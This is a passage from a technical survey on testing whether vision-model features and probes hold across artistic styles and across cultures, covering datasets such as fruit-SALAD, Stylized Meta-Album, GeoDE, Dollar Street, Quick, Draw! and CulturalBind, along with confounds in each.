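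A pictogram shows an object's outline and almost nothing else. A solid black teapot has no visible material, so it is neither a positive nor a negative example of "porcelain". A pictogram can also stand for something it doesn't depict. A teapot on a door may mean "café", and a feature that responds to the sign could be responding to the object or to the message, so the two need separate labels.

Style and content are harder to separate in a cartoon dog that walks upright in trousers, because human posture often accompanies the cartoon style. The posture is still content, since an artist could draw the same dog on all fours and a photographer could catch a real dog on its hind legs. If a dog feature doesn't respond to the cartoon dog, the posture may be the reason, and a small test set with both postures in both styles would show whether it is.

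### Three questions about one feature

The claim that a feature "generalises across styles" can mean different things, each with its own test:

- **Does the feature fire in every style?** Keep the feature and its threshold fixed, and report recall and false alarms separately for each style.
- **Does one probe transfer from photographs to drawings?** Fit the probe on photographs only, then test it on drawings with and without the concept.
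- **Does the model represent style itself?** Use the names of styles as labels, and test whether a probe can predict "ink drawing" whatever the subject is.

A model can represent style strongly and still have a teapot feature that works in every style. Suppose that turning a photograph into a drawing adds roughly the same vector s to its representation h. The teapot probe's score, before the function that squeezes it into a probability, then changes from w·h + b to

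w·(h + s) + b = (w·h + b) + w·s

If w is perpendicular to s, the score stays the same however long s is. If not, every drawing's score moves by w·s.

Suppose photographs with teapots score around +3, other photographs score around −3, and the threshold is 0. If w·s is −4, drawn teapots score around −1 and other drawings around −7. The probe flags no drawn teapots, so its recall on drawings is 0. But it still ranks drawn teapots above other drawings, so its average precision within drawings is close to 1, and a lower threshold would restore its recall. If drawn teapots and other drawings both scored around −2, a new threshold would not help, and only refitting the probe on drawings could show whether the model separates them at all.

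Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two failures. Olson and colleagues found that DINOv2 was less accurate on sketches than on photographs, and both failures could have contributed to the drop. A ranking score within each style is therefore worth reporting alongside a thresholded one.

### A neuron for photographs, drawings and words

The best-known early example of a feature that responds to a concept across visual styles comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), which studied single neurons in a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder. Neuron 244 in the penultimate layer responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". The paper compares it with a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and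 her name. It contrasts it with a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to faces in photographs but not significantly to drawn faces.

The comparison is limited because it involves different concepts in networks with different training. Spider-Man comes from comics, so drawings of him are common. The neuron also responds to writing, so the lettering on a comic cover could activate it. Covering the words would test that. A few examples in each medium show that the neuron can respond to drawings, but not how many drawings of Spider-Man it misses.

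Later work on CLIP suggests that this kind of sharing is uneven. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines why CLIP models did poorly on quickdraw images (hasty doodles) of object classes they had not seen as doodles before. The final representations of doodles appeared to line up with those of other pictures, but in the intermediate layers, both the representations and the circuits (the parts of the network that contribute to recognising a class) differed noticeably from those for other kinds of image.

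The paper concludes that a model must share enough intermediate features and circuitry between styles to generalise. The evidence fits that explanation but relies heavily on doodles, an unusual kind of drawing that may be hard for CLIP for other reasons too. The more practical lesson is to check several layers when testing a feature, because a model may process two styles differently even if they look alike at the output.

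### Crossing fruit with style

A crossed design removes the link between subject and style by including every combination equally often. *fruit-SALAD* (Ohm, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) is such a set, with 10 kinds of fruit in 10 styles and 100 images of each combination, 10,000 in all.

Ohm and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text prompts. By trial and error, they produced a picture of an apple in each style to serve as that style's reference. They then generated the other fruits with StyleAligned, a technique that lets the generator use the reference image when making a new one. They checked every image in grids of 100 and replaced the bad ones, such as those with an unrecognisable fruit, but accepted flaws like a double stem. They acknowledge that their own taste may have biased the selection.

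Take one watercolour apple as the query. The rest of the set divides as follows.

| Relation to the query | Images |
|---|---|
| Same fruit, same style | 99 |
| Same fruit, another style | 900 |
| Same style, another fruit | 900 |
| Another fruit, another style | 8,100 |

Write d_F for the query's average distance, in the model's representation, from the 900 other-style apples, d_S for its distance from the 900 other watercolours and d_N for its distance from the 8,100 images that share neither property. If d_F is smaller than d_S, sharing a fruit brings images closer together than sharing a style does. A simple way to turn this into a weight is

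fruit weight = (d_N − d_F) / [(d_N − d_F) + (d_N − d_S)]

In an invented example where d_N = 10, d_F = 6 and d_S = 9, sharing a fruit brings images 4 units closer and sharing a style brings them 1 unit closer, so the fruit weight for that query is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The model's fruit weight is the average over all 10,000 queries.

Ohm and colleagues included three artificial reference models that make such a formula easy to check. The first records only the fruit, the second only the style, and the third both. All three use lists of zeros and ones. With ordinary distances, their fruit weights are 1, 0 and 0.5.

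The paper compares complete tables of distances between the 100 combinations for 17 pretrained networks, three measures of image complexity (such as file size) and the three reference models. Each entry is an average over 10,000 pairs of images. Ohm and colleagues report clear differences in how much the models weigh fruit and style, but they present them mostly as heatmaps and don't give one weight per model. They mention the common belief that CLIP captures meaning while DINO focuses more on visual features, which they say is hard to validate. They have published the vectors for every image, so others can calculate the weights.

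Such weights are useful for ranking models but mean little on their own, because they depend on the styles chosen and the distance used. Ohm and colleagues chose styles that are easy to tell apart, and a set with ten subtle variations on watercolour would give a higher fruit weight for the same model. They used Mahalanobis distance, which rescales and decorrelates the numbers in a representation, so a property that accounts for much of the variation counts for less than it would with ordinary distances.

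To check the images, they counted how many of each image's 100 nearest neighbours showed the same fruit in the same style. A combination passed if at least one model recognised it well enough. Watercolour apples and oranges were the hardest and needed several rounds of generation.

The same images can test a single feature. For example, one could fit an apple probe on nine styles, test it on the 100 apples and 900 other fruits in the tenth, and repeat until every style has been the test style once. The lowest of the ten scores is as informative as the average. Each score still covers only one particular look of a style, because all the images in a style share one reference image. Every reference image shows an apple, so the images of other fruits may also contain traces of apple.

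### Style that distances miss

A model may represent style even when images in the same style are not close together. The University of Toronto poster page *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* shows how large the gap between the two can be. The researchers used frozen ViT-B models, which are mid-sized vision transformers with 768 numbers per class token, trained in five ways: supervised classification, CLIP, BEiT-3, DINOv3 and MAE. An MAE, or masked autoencoder, learns by filling in hidden patches of an image.

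For the style test, they combined photographs of objects from THINGS with 1,000 styles from ArtBench, a collection of artworks. The examples on the poster are single works, such as *The Starry Night* and *The Great Wave*, so a "style" here seems to be the look of one picture and not a whole movement. A style-transfer method called AdaIN made the combinations. It passes the photograph and the artwork through a network and adjusts each channel of the photograph's features:

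new c = sd(a) × (c − mean(c)) / sd(c) + mean(a)

where c holds the values of one channel across the photograph, a holds those of the same channel for the artwork, and sd is the standard deviation. A decoder turns the adjusted features back into an image.

The researchers first searched for each image's nearest neighbour and checked whether it had the same style. In the late layers of all five models, it did less than 1% of the time. The set contains the same object in many styles, and the nearest neighbour was usually one of those images. An image picked at random would match the style about 0.1% of the time if all 1,000 styles were equally common, so even a score under 1% could be above chance.

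They then fitted a linear map from the 768 numbers to 256, using batches with 16 images from each of 32 styles. Training pulled images in the same style together and pushed images in different styles apart. After this mapping, an image's nearest neighbour shared its style about 88% of the time. A separate map, fitted on object labels, recovered the object from the same class token. Short slices of the style vector worked nearly as well as all 256 numbers when rescaled to unit length.

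Content still leaked into the style maps. The share of wrong neighbours that showed the same class of object as the query grew with larger maps and deeper layers. The researchers say that stronger probes make more of these mistakes, but the share can grow even if the number falls. For example, if a weak probe makes 100 errors, 20 of them within the object class, and a strong one makes 12 errors, 6 of them within it, the share rises from 20% to 50% while the number falls from 20 to 6.

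Style also affected the content maps. The poster shows 30 mistakes by the content map for DINOv3. In one, the nearest neighbour of a broccoli was a lobster in the same style. The two images shared a style in 21 of the 30 mistakes, but this is not an error rate because the researchers picked the examples by hand.

The 88% score shows that a linear map can recover the channel averages and spreads that AdaIN puts into an image. An untrained network might also preserve some of these, so its score would be a useful baseline. The result is weaker evidence about whether the models represent cubism or engraving.

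The poster's other test used an image generator, guided by outlines, to turn photographs of scenes into line drawings in gradual steps. For the final line drawings, the nearest neighbour in DINOv3's representation belonged to the right scene category 97.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for MAE, which has the same architecture.

This large difference must come from the training. But the University of Toronto researchers searched by raw distance in this test, and their own style test shows how much that method can miss. MAE may represent the category in a form that only a probe would reveal. The researchers also don't specify in the poster whether they searched among photographs or other line drawings, and only a search among photographs would show that a scene's representation stays similar when the style changes. Both tests used synthetic images, one made by style transfer and the other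 by diffusion, so the results may not hold for drawings by people.

### Collected artworks and sketches

Researchers who want pictures made by people have mostly relied on a few older collections. PACS (2017) contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. DomainNet (2019) adds clip art, infographics and doodles. ImageNet-R (2021) shows ImageNet categories as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch has pencil sketches of the standard 1,000 categories. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, which announced Goh and colleagues' work, described the two ImageNet sets as stress tests of whether CLIP recognises objects in sketches, cartoons and statues.

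*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) gives image counts for three of these sets and for its own, which uses style transfer. The table also includes fruit-SALAD.

| Set | Origin of the styles | Concepts × styles | Images | Images per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | collected | 7 × 4 | 9,991 | 80 to 816 |
| DomainNet | collected | 345 × 6 | 596,006 | 10 to 901 |
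| ImageNet-R | collected | 200 × 15 | 30,000 | 1 to 204 |
| Stylized Meta-Album, birds | style transfer | 20 × 20 | 90,620 | 213 to 273 |
| fruit-SALAD | text prompts | 10 × 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

ImageNet-R averages only ten images per combination of category and style. Some combinations have no images, since one of the 15 styles covers just 106 of the 200 categories. If a feature fires on half of ten images, the standard error of that share is 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hundred images. ImageNet-R can therefore show that a feature does worse on sculptures overall, but rarely that it misses sculpted teapots.

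Uneven numbers also create confounds. In the earlier calculation with paintings and photographs, a probe that detected only style scored 90% because most teapot images were paintings. Real collections contain many such links between subject and style, because artists choose subjects to suit their style and museums collect some subjects more than others.

Limpijankit and colleagues found a model that had apparently learned one of these links. They had Qwen3, a vision-language model, name the style of paintings, and broke down its internal representations into 128 recurring visual concepts. The model associated a concept for trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the art historians did. Using Romantic paintings to test a "forest" feature across styles would raise the same difficulty in reverse, because the style label would already predict the forest.

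With sketches, the confound is more often the layout. Many show one object in the middle of a blank page, while photographs have backgrounds. A feature could fire more reliably on sketches because nothing else is in the picture. Doodles also vary with the culture of the people who draw them. Sketch collections have been online for years, so they may be in the training data of models trained on web images.

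### Style transfer

Stylized Meta-Album avoids uneven combinations by applying every style to every photograph. Its 12 datasets cover subjects such as birds, aircraft and plant diseases, and each has 20 classes in 20 styles. In total, there are 4,800 combinations of class and style and about 2.9 million images. The styles come from web searches for artistic movements and natural scenes, so a bird may appear in the colours and textures of a cloud. The older Stylized-ImageNet gives each photograph only one style, so it can't be used to compare the same photograph across styles.

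Mussard and colleagues chose AdaIN for its speed, at 0.02 seconds per image. An earlier method produced better pictures but took over a minute. Within each channel, AdaIN applies the same adjustment across the whole image, so it changes colours and textures but largely keeps the photograph's layout. A "cubist" guitar is therefore a photographed guitar with a cubist palette and brushwork, and its outline stays in one piece.

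This confounds style with texture. A feature that depends on outlines will appear to hold across all 20 styles, even if it would fail on a real cubist painting. Most of the probes in the earlier figure-ground study performed well on images with replaced textures, so for many models texture is probably the easier part of a style change to handle.

The selection of styles makes the test easier still. Mussard and colleagues began with 50 candidates and kept those that preserved the subject. As a check, they measured

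fidelity = accuracy on stylised images / accuracy on the original photographs

using a linear classifier on features from EfficientNetV2, and every style they kept scored above 0.8. They needed recognisable images, and checking thousands by eye would have taken too long. But if a model has already found all the styles fairly easy, they are less likely to expose a feature that fails. Human checks of a sample would avoid this, because they would keep the styles that people can read and models can't.

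Their way of splitting the data is worth copying because it keeps all versions of a photograph together, either for fitting or for testing. Otherwise, a probe fitted on one version of a photograph could recognise the same bird in another version from its pose. Researchers can also use the full grid to create a confound of known strength. Mussard and colleagues did this by tying each class to one style and keeping only 5%, 10% or 20% of the other combinations in the training set.

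### Paired stylisation and steering

One can also pair a picture with a restyled copy of itself. In *OmniConsistency*, Song, Liu and Shou (2025) made 2,600 such pairs to train an image-stylisation tool. The pairs cover 22 styles, including oil painting, pixel art and American cartoon. The researchers used GPT-4o to help produce the images, and people filtered out those that did not preserve the original's identity and layout.

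Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used the pairs to find style directions in six vision-language models. For each style, they averaged the change in the representation over 100 pairs:

v = average of [h(stylised image) − h(original image)]

Both images show the same subject, so most of its contribution cancels. They then added v to the representation of a new image, one layer at a time, and asked GPT-4o to judge whether the model's description now expressed the style. Unlike an ordinary probe, this tests whether the model uses the direction v.

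At the best layer, adding the style vector worked in 56.2% of cases for the larger Qwen3-VL model but only 11.8% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The average over the six models was 25.7%, compared with 58.7% for vectors that represent objects. These averages don't show that the models represent objects better than styles, because the two tests differed. Deng and colleagues took the object vectors from a different kind of image pair, in which an editor had removed the object. They also asked the models to describe the style in the style test and the whole image in the object test.

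Deng and colleagues also measured how evenly the effect was spread over the layers, on a scale from 0 (concentrated in one place) to 1 (perfectly even). Styles scored 0.34 on average and objects 0.07, which they interpret as a sign that style is distributed throughout the network. Another possibility is that a few scattered successes look like an even spread when steering rarely works at any layer. For styles, the models in which steering worked worst generally had the most even spread, with a rank correlation of −0.94 across the six models.

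Pairing removes most differences in subject, but it introduces a confound with the generator. The stylised image is GPT-4o's work and the original usually isn't, so v may include a component g for whatever marks GPT-4o leaves. Since g would be roughly the same for every style, comparing two styles removes it:

(cartoon + g) − (oil painting + g) = cartoon − oil painting

Another remedy is to pass the originals through the same generator with an instruction to keep them photographic. Neither remedy corrects for the filtering. People kept only copies that preserved the layout, so the pairs again exclude images like the cubist guitar and provide little evidence about styles that rearrange the layout.

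### Matching parts across styles

Testing whether a model connects the spout of a photographed teapot with the spout of a drawn one requires labels for parts of an image, because a label for the whole image doesn't show where the spout is. In *Self-Supervised Spatial Correspondence Across Modalities*, Shrivastava and Owens (2025) marked corresponding points on images in different styles to test this. For each of 50 prompts, they generated one image in each of 10 styles, including anime, watercolour and pixel art. The 10 images for each prompt form 45 pairs, so the full set of 500 images gives 2,250 comparisons.

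The simplest method uses DINOv2's representations to find the patch in the other image that is most similar to the patch at a marked point. SD-DINO combines DINOv2's representations with those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Shrivastava and Owens instead trained a matching network and adjusted DINOv2 at the same time. They also tested all three methods on PSC6K, which pairs photographs with sketches drawn by people. The table shows the percentage of points that each method placed correctly under a strict and a looser tolerance.

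| Method | Styles, strict | Styles, loose | Photo and sketch, strict | Photo and sketch, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, most similar patch | 23.1 | 56.5 | 11.5 | 31.7 |
| SD-DINO | 60.1 | 80.7 | 33.1 | 70.5 |
| Trained matching network | 69.3 | 84.2 | 53.6 | 82.2 |

Frozen DINOv2 did worst, and all three methods did worse on human sketches than on generated styles. This is a reason not to rely on generated styles alone, although the two sets also differ in their subjects and marked points. The trained network had an advantage because it learned from 100,000 images from the same generator in the same ten styles.

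DINOv2's low scores don't necessarily mean that it represents drawn and photographed parts differently. Its score more than doubles under the looser tolerance, so it often finds roughly the right place but not the exact point, and choosing among square patches limits its precision. Measuring the effect of style would require matching the same kinds of points between two photographs, then taking the difference between that score and the cross-style score. Reporting the 45 pairs of styles separately would also help, since an average doesn't show whether DINOv2 scores poorly on every change of style or mainly on those involving pixel art.

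## Testing whether a feature holds across cultures

A feature that works in one country can fail in another, even when every test image is an ordinary photograph. Redrawing a photographed teapot in ink changes the visual style but not the teapot. Between countries, teapots themselves may look different, or people may disagree about whether to call an object a teapot.

### Three kinds of cultural variation

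People in different places often share a concept but use different versions of the object. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains photographs of common objects collected from people around the world, and its stoves with only one or two burners came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia. All of its stoves are positive examples of "stove", but a second label for the form, such as "two burners, no oven", helps to show whether a low score in one region comes from a form that the feature misses everywhere. The negatives should be other things from the same kitchens. If the stoves came from Thai homes and the negatives from German ones, a probe could tell them apart by the room.

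In other cases, people disagree about what to call the same object. Injera is a soft Ethiopian flatbread that cooks make by pouring fermented batter onto a hot plate. Some people would call it bread, and others would say it is closer to a pancake. Whether the test set labels it a positive or a negative for "bread", it will penalise some features for responses that aren't mistakes about what is in the picture. It is safer to label the images "injera", record how annotators from several places answer the question "Is this bread?", and report the feature's response to them separately from the main score. Rice and porridge can still serve as clear negatives.

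Image sets draw category boundaries in different places. GeoDE had too few stoves until its organisers defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects, has a picture of charcoal from a home in Togo under "stove/hob". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabelled Dollar Street and also found clay pots and cooler boxes under "refrigerator" and a straw mat under "bed". It used language models to name the object in each photograph and compare the name with the original topic. On average, 38% of the images in a topic did not match. Some of those mismatches are probably the models' errors, but a probe fitted on the "refrigerator" images would still learn partly from clay pots.

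Other concepts belong mainly to one culture. The nadaswaram is a South Indian wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell, often played at weddings. People who know the instrument have to label the pictures, because others may mistake it for an oboe. This resemblance also makes oboes good negatives. Pictures of South Indian weddings without the instrument are just as important, since a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising weddings. A researcher can't vary the region, because almost all pictures of the nadaswaram come from one, but can vary the setting by using photographs from concert halls, workshops and museums.

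### Country as a stand-in for culture

Image sets usually record the country where someone took a photograph, because country is easier to establish than culture. But this means a Vietnamese family's kitchen in Berlin is labelled German, and a farmhouse and a city flat in the same country get the same label.

Some sets use finer divisions. CVQA, a collection of questions about pictures from many countries, groups its questions by country and language, with separate groups for Amharic and Oromo in Ethiopia and for Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and other languages in India. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) treats most of these country-language pairs as separate cultures. These groups are still broad, since two Tamil speakers may differ in religion, wealth and where they live.

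Regional labels are coarser than country labels. GeoDE's "Africa" photographs come mostly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and its "West Asia" photographs mostly from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. A result for "Africa" in GeoDE is therefore weak evidence about Ethiopia or Senegal.

Comparing a feature's recall within countries as well as between them helps show whether a difference is cultural. If recall differs as much between two Indian cities as between India and Brazil, the national averages are weak evidence of a cultural difference. Conclusions should also stay close to what the test set recorded. The data can support the claim that a feature misses more stoves in photographs from Nigeria, but not the much broader claim that it doesn't understand Nigerian culture.

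### Typical forms in 2.6 billion sketches

To label the different forms of a concept, researchers first need to know which forms people have in mind. Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, using drawings from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to sketch something while a neural network tries to identify it. The data contain 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts from 236 countries and territories.

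To find recurring forms, Pera and colleagues kept the 100 countries with the most drawings and took at most 10,000 drawings per concept from each, for a total of about 223 million. They used a small DINOv2 model to turn each sketch into 384 numbers, then reduced these to a two-dimensional map for each concept. A clustering algorithm marked the dense areas of each map as forms. It treated scattered drawings and clusters with less than 1% of the sketches as noise. Where a map was too noisy for this method, they laid a grid over it and joined neighbouring dense cells.

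The median concept had two forms. Doughnuts had one, pizzas split into slices and whole pies, and watermelons had nine. Fish split into left-facing and right-facing forms, so two forms don't always reflect different ideas of what a thing looks like.

The next step was to compare countries. For each country and form, Pera and colleagues calculated

odds ratio = (a / b) × (d / c)

where a is the number of the country's drawings in that form, b the number of its drawings in the concept's other forms, and c and d are the same two numbers for all other countries together. Suppose a country drew 600 pizza slices and 400 whole pizzas, and the rest of the world drew 5,000 of each. The odds ratio for slices is 600/400 × 5,000/5,000, or 1.5, so the country favours slices. Two countries are similar if their odds ratios are close across the forms of a concept, and averaging over the concepts gives one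 similarity score for each pair of countries.

They compared these scores with two other measures. The first was a published index of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values and beliefs. The main analysis used the survey's 2010–2014 wave, which covers 51 of the 100 countries. For the second measure, they translated the 344 concept names into each country's main language and used a language model to convert each name into numbers that they could compare across languages.

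Each measure gave a network in which countries are points and the strongest similarities are links. Pera and colleagues measured how far the sketch network and the word network overlapped with the survey network, counting shared links, shared neighbours and shared groups of countries. They divided every overlap by the overlap with a randomised network:

lift = overlap with survey network / overlap with randomised network

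To take an example with invented overlaps, if the sketch network shared 33% of its links with the survey network and 10% with the randomised one, its lift would be 3.3. If the word network's figures were 25% and 10%, its lift would be 2.5, and the sketch network's lift would be 32% higher (3.3/2.5 = 1.32). The real figure is also 32%, the median over the three kinds of overlap and many choices of how many links to keep. It is a ratio of overlaps, and doesn't mean that sketches explain 32% more about a culture.

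The comparison may also favour sketches. The word measure treats all countries with the same main language identically, so Australia and Italy get the same score as the United States and Italy. It therefore can't detect cultural differences between Australia and the United States, while sketches can. Some of the 32% may come from this limitation and not from an advantage of pictures over words. Repeating the analysis with one country per language would be fairer.

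The data have other limits. Players in the United States made 41.3% of the sketches, although the cap of 10,000 reduces their influence on the clusters. The game infers each player's country from the IP address, and the data don't include age, education or income. Players also need a device, an internet connection and free time. The 20-second limit rewards simple drawings, and the median sketch took 9.6 seconds.

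A less obvious limit, but a more important one for culture, is that the data include only sketches that the network recognised. The network learned from players' drawings. If most of the teapots it learned from had a handle at the back, it may have failed to recognise some with a handle at the side, and those drawings would be missing. It could also recognise a drawing and end the round before the player added a detail typical of the region. The median of two forms could therefore be too low.

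The sketches can guide the choice of forms and hard negatives for probing. The cluster closest to pizza slices was triangles, while whole pizzas ranked only 284th. Triangles would therefore be hard negatives when a pizza probe is tested on slices, but easy ones when it is tested on whole pizzas. The clusters make poor labels for testing DINOv2 because they came from its representation and are bound to be fairly separable in it. It would be better for people to label the forms, or at least for a different model to find them.

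The full dataset isn't public, but Google shared it with Pera and colleagues under a non-disclosure agreement. They say that a sample of 50 million drawings, about 2% of the total, is available from Google Creative Lab. The sample averages about 145,000 drawings per concept, far more than a linear probe needs, though it may include very few from countries with few players. An earlier study that Pera and colleagues cite found cultural differences in just a few million of the drawings.

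### Photographs with regions and incomes

Photographs avoid the time limit and the guessing game, but they bring in everything else that differs between homes. Income is the clearest example. Suppose a "stove" feature finds 90% of stoves in higher-income homes and 60% in lower-income ones, whatever the country. In country A, 80% of the photographs come from higher-income homes, and in country B only 20% do. Then

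recall in A = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%
recall in B = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

The 18-point gap looks like a difference between countries, but it comes entirely from income. Comparing homes with similar incomes would make it disappear.

Dollar Street makes such comparisons possible because it records household income. It has 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, taken by professional and volunteer photographers and sorted into 291 topics. Monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for purchasing power. Coverage is very uneven across countries, with 4,704 images from India and 45 from Canada. An average topic has about two photographs per country, so researchers have to group countries into regions or incomes into broad bands to compare photographs of one kind of object.

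GeoDE has fewer concepts and more images of each. More than 4,500 paid workers took 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object in six regions, or about 258 for each object and region. They were told to photograph a single, well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the picture, and to use no filters. This limits differences in framing, but kitchens, streets and phones still vary between regions, and the dataset is not balanced by income. To test whether backgrounds reveal the region, researchers can cover the object in every photograph and train a probe to predict the region from the rest. If the probe does well, the backgrounds carry enough information to mislead an object probe.

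A test set that took some regions from GeoDE and others from Dollar Street would confound region with source, as other combined collections do. A linear classifier could tell the two datasets apart with 96.1% accuracy, though this may be partly because they contain different objects and regions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured accuracy on GeoDE by region. The table shows results for an early CLIP model, used without any fitting, and for two linear classifiers on the same frozen ResNet-50, one trained only on ImageNet photographs and the other on a mixture of ImageNet and GeoDE.

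| Classifier | Africa | East Asia | Southeast Asia | Americas | West Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.7% | 79.9% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Fitted on ImageNet | 62.7% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Fitted on ImageNet and GeoDE | 86.7% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 90.0% |

All three did best on Europe. The last two rows are relevant to probing because they differ only in the images used to fit the classifier. Adding GeoDE photographs raised accuracy in Africa by 24 points, so the frozen representation contained a lot of information that the first classifier had not learned to use. The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3, but Africa's error rate went from 24% higher than Europe's to 33% higher. The added images helped everywhere, but whether they made the classifier fairer depends on whether one compares the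 gap in accuracy or the ratio of error rates.

Averages also hide large differences between objects. CLIP recognised more than 88% of fences in Europe but only about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, at least one region fell outside the 95% range expected from chance, though with six regions per object, this would happen for roughly 10 objects by chance alone. The researchers also tested a 99.9% range, and 21 objects still had at least one region outside it. Chance would produce fewer than one such object, so the regional differences are real for many objects.

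These are 2023 results, and later models are more accurate. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models will handle unfamiliar images, includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models it ranked highest did better for every income group, but they gained more percentage points for higher-income homes. General progress therefore does not seem to have removed the income gap. The test covered monthly incomes from $210 to $1,841, so it left out the poorest and richest homes in the full collection.

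Part of the gap comes from the labels. Nwatu and colleagues replaced object names with descriptions of what the object does, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed". This reduced the difference between CLIP's scores for high- and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points. Unlike the word "bed", the description fits a straw mat as well as a bed frame. A probe has no text input to rephrase, but its labels can cause the same problem. If mats count as beds, a probe fitted mostly on bed frames will appear to fail in poorer homes, even if its direction represents bed frames perfectly.

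### Sets of culture-specific concepts

GeoDE's organisers chose kinds of object that people can find in every region, so the set can't be used to test features for objects like the nadaswaram. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled Dollar Street, including calabashes and earthen pots, and checked whether other datasets had categories for them. GeoDE had none of them, ImageNet had 8, and Open Images, with almost 20,000 categories, had 61.

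Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, built CulturalBind to cover such concepts. It has 3,216 images of 1,090 concepts from 14 regions, or about three images per concept. Almost 40% of the concepts are foods and drinks. Coverage is best in Asia, with 199 concepts from Eastern Asia compared with 19 from Northern Africa.

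Some of its concepts come from CROPE, a smaller set from five regions, checked by native speakers, so the two tests are not independent. GlobalRG, a 2024 benchmark by Bhatia and colleagues, tests whether models can retrieve pictures of universal concepts from many countries and locate culture-specific objects in an image. The object locations could help check whether a feature responds to the object or to its surroundings.

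*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CultureBench, a set of 7,932 samples collected through web searches. The samples belong to 15 groups defined by language and region, such as Japanese, Polish and Arabic. Of these samples, 70% are used for training, 20% for testing and a separate 10% for locating neurons that respond to a culture.

The number of images per label largely determines what each set can do.

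| Set | Average images per label | Can it train a probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, Draw!, public sample | 145,000 per concept | yes, for drawings |
| GeoDE | 258 per object and region | yes |
| Dollar Street | 132 per topic | yes, for broad topics with checked labels |
| CultureBench | 370 training images per cultural group | for the group, but not for single concepts |
| CulturalBind | 3 per concept | no |
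| CROPE and GlobalRG | designed as tests | no |

Three images are too few even to test a probe for one concept. If the probe recognises all three, its true recall could still be as low as 29%, the lower end of a 95% interval. CulturalBind is more useful when researchers combine many concepts. For example, they could take one image of each instrument and check whether the nearest of several candidates shows the same instrument. The average score over hundreds of concepts would measure how well a model separates culture-specific things in general. To study "nadaswaram" itself, researchers would have to collect at least a few dozen more photographs to fit a probe and keep CulturalBind's images for the test.

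CulturalBind also has few unusual examples. GPT-5.2 scored each image against the concept's Wikipedia summary, and Nikandrou and colleagues kept only the representative ones. This removes mistakes, but also some of the variation needed to test generalisation.

Current models still do badly on it. GPT-5.2 produced an acceptable description 90.5% of the time when given only the name of a concept, but it named the concept only 44.6% of the time when given a picture. The figures were 82.8% and 43.1% for the largest Gemma 3 model, and 77.4% and 36.3% for the largest Qwen3-VL model tested. Making Qwen3-VL eight times larger raised its description score by 21 points but its recognition score by less than 2. GPT-5.2's score may be slightly inflated, because the model helped select the images.

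Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that models often contain knowledge about a concept but can't retrieve it from a picture. The image encoder may still represent the concept in these cases. An earlier probe identified dog breeds that the complete model could not name, and a probe might also identify nadaswarams that the complete model can't. Testing this would require a probe for each concept in a sample, and therefore more images than any of these sets has.

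### Neurons that respond to a culture

The neuron analysis in CultureBench covers image generators, whereas most probing studies examine models that take images as input. Shi and colleagues studied PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion, which generate images from prompts in several languages, to find out why a prompt such as "silver milk jug" in a local language often produces an image without any regional character.

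They compared pairs of prompts with and without a cultural modifier, as in "Italian architecture" and "architecture". First they found the layer of the text encoder, the part that processes the prompt, in which words like "Italian" had the most influence on the noun. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer's attention values and scored each latent on prompts with the modifier:

score = (share of prompts on which it is active) × (average activation when active)

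They chose the highest-scoring latents, left out those that also responded strongly to prompts without the modifier, and called the rest culture-sensitive neurons. To test these neurons, they switched them off and generated new images from prompts with modifiers. They then used two vision-language models to classify each image by culture.

| Condition | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
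| Prompt with cultural modifier | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Same, with random neurons off | 33.0% | 42.5% |
| Same, with culture-sensitive neurons off | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| Prompt without modifier | 21.7% | 23.1% |

The selected neurons matter more than random ones. Amplifying them raised PEA-Diffusion's score on prompts without a modifier from 21.7% to 33.9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the generators have the cultural knowledge but that ordinary nouns don't activate it.

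In the last two rows of the table, switching off the neurons lowered the score well below its level without the word "Italian", almost to the 6.7% that guessing among 15 groups would give PEA-Diffusion. Switching them off therefore seems to do more than remove the effect of that word. The neurons may also carry cues from the language of the prompt, or switching them off may damage the image. The comparison reports no measure of image quality that would distinguish these explanations.

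The researchers found these neurons using words, and a latent that only detects the word "Italian" in a prompt would pass the selection. The neurons are therefore not evidence about vision models either, such as whether an image encoder responds to Italian buildings.

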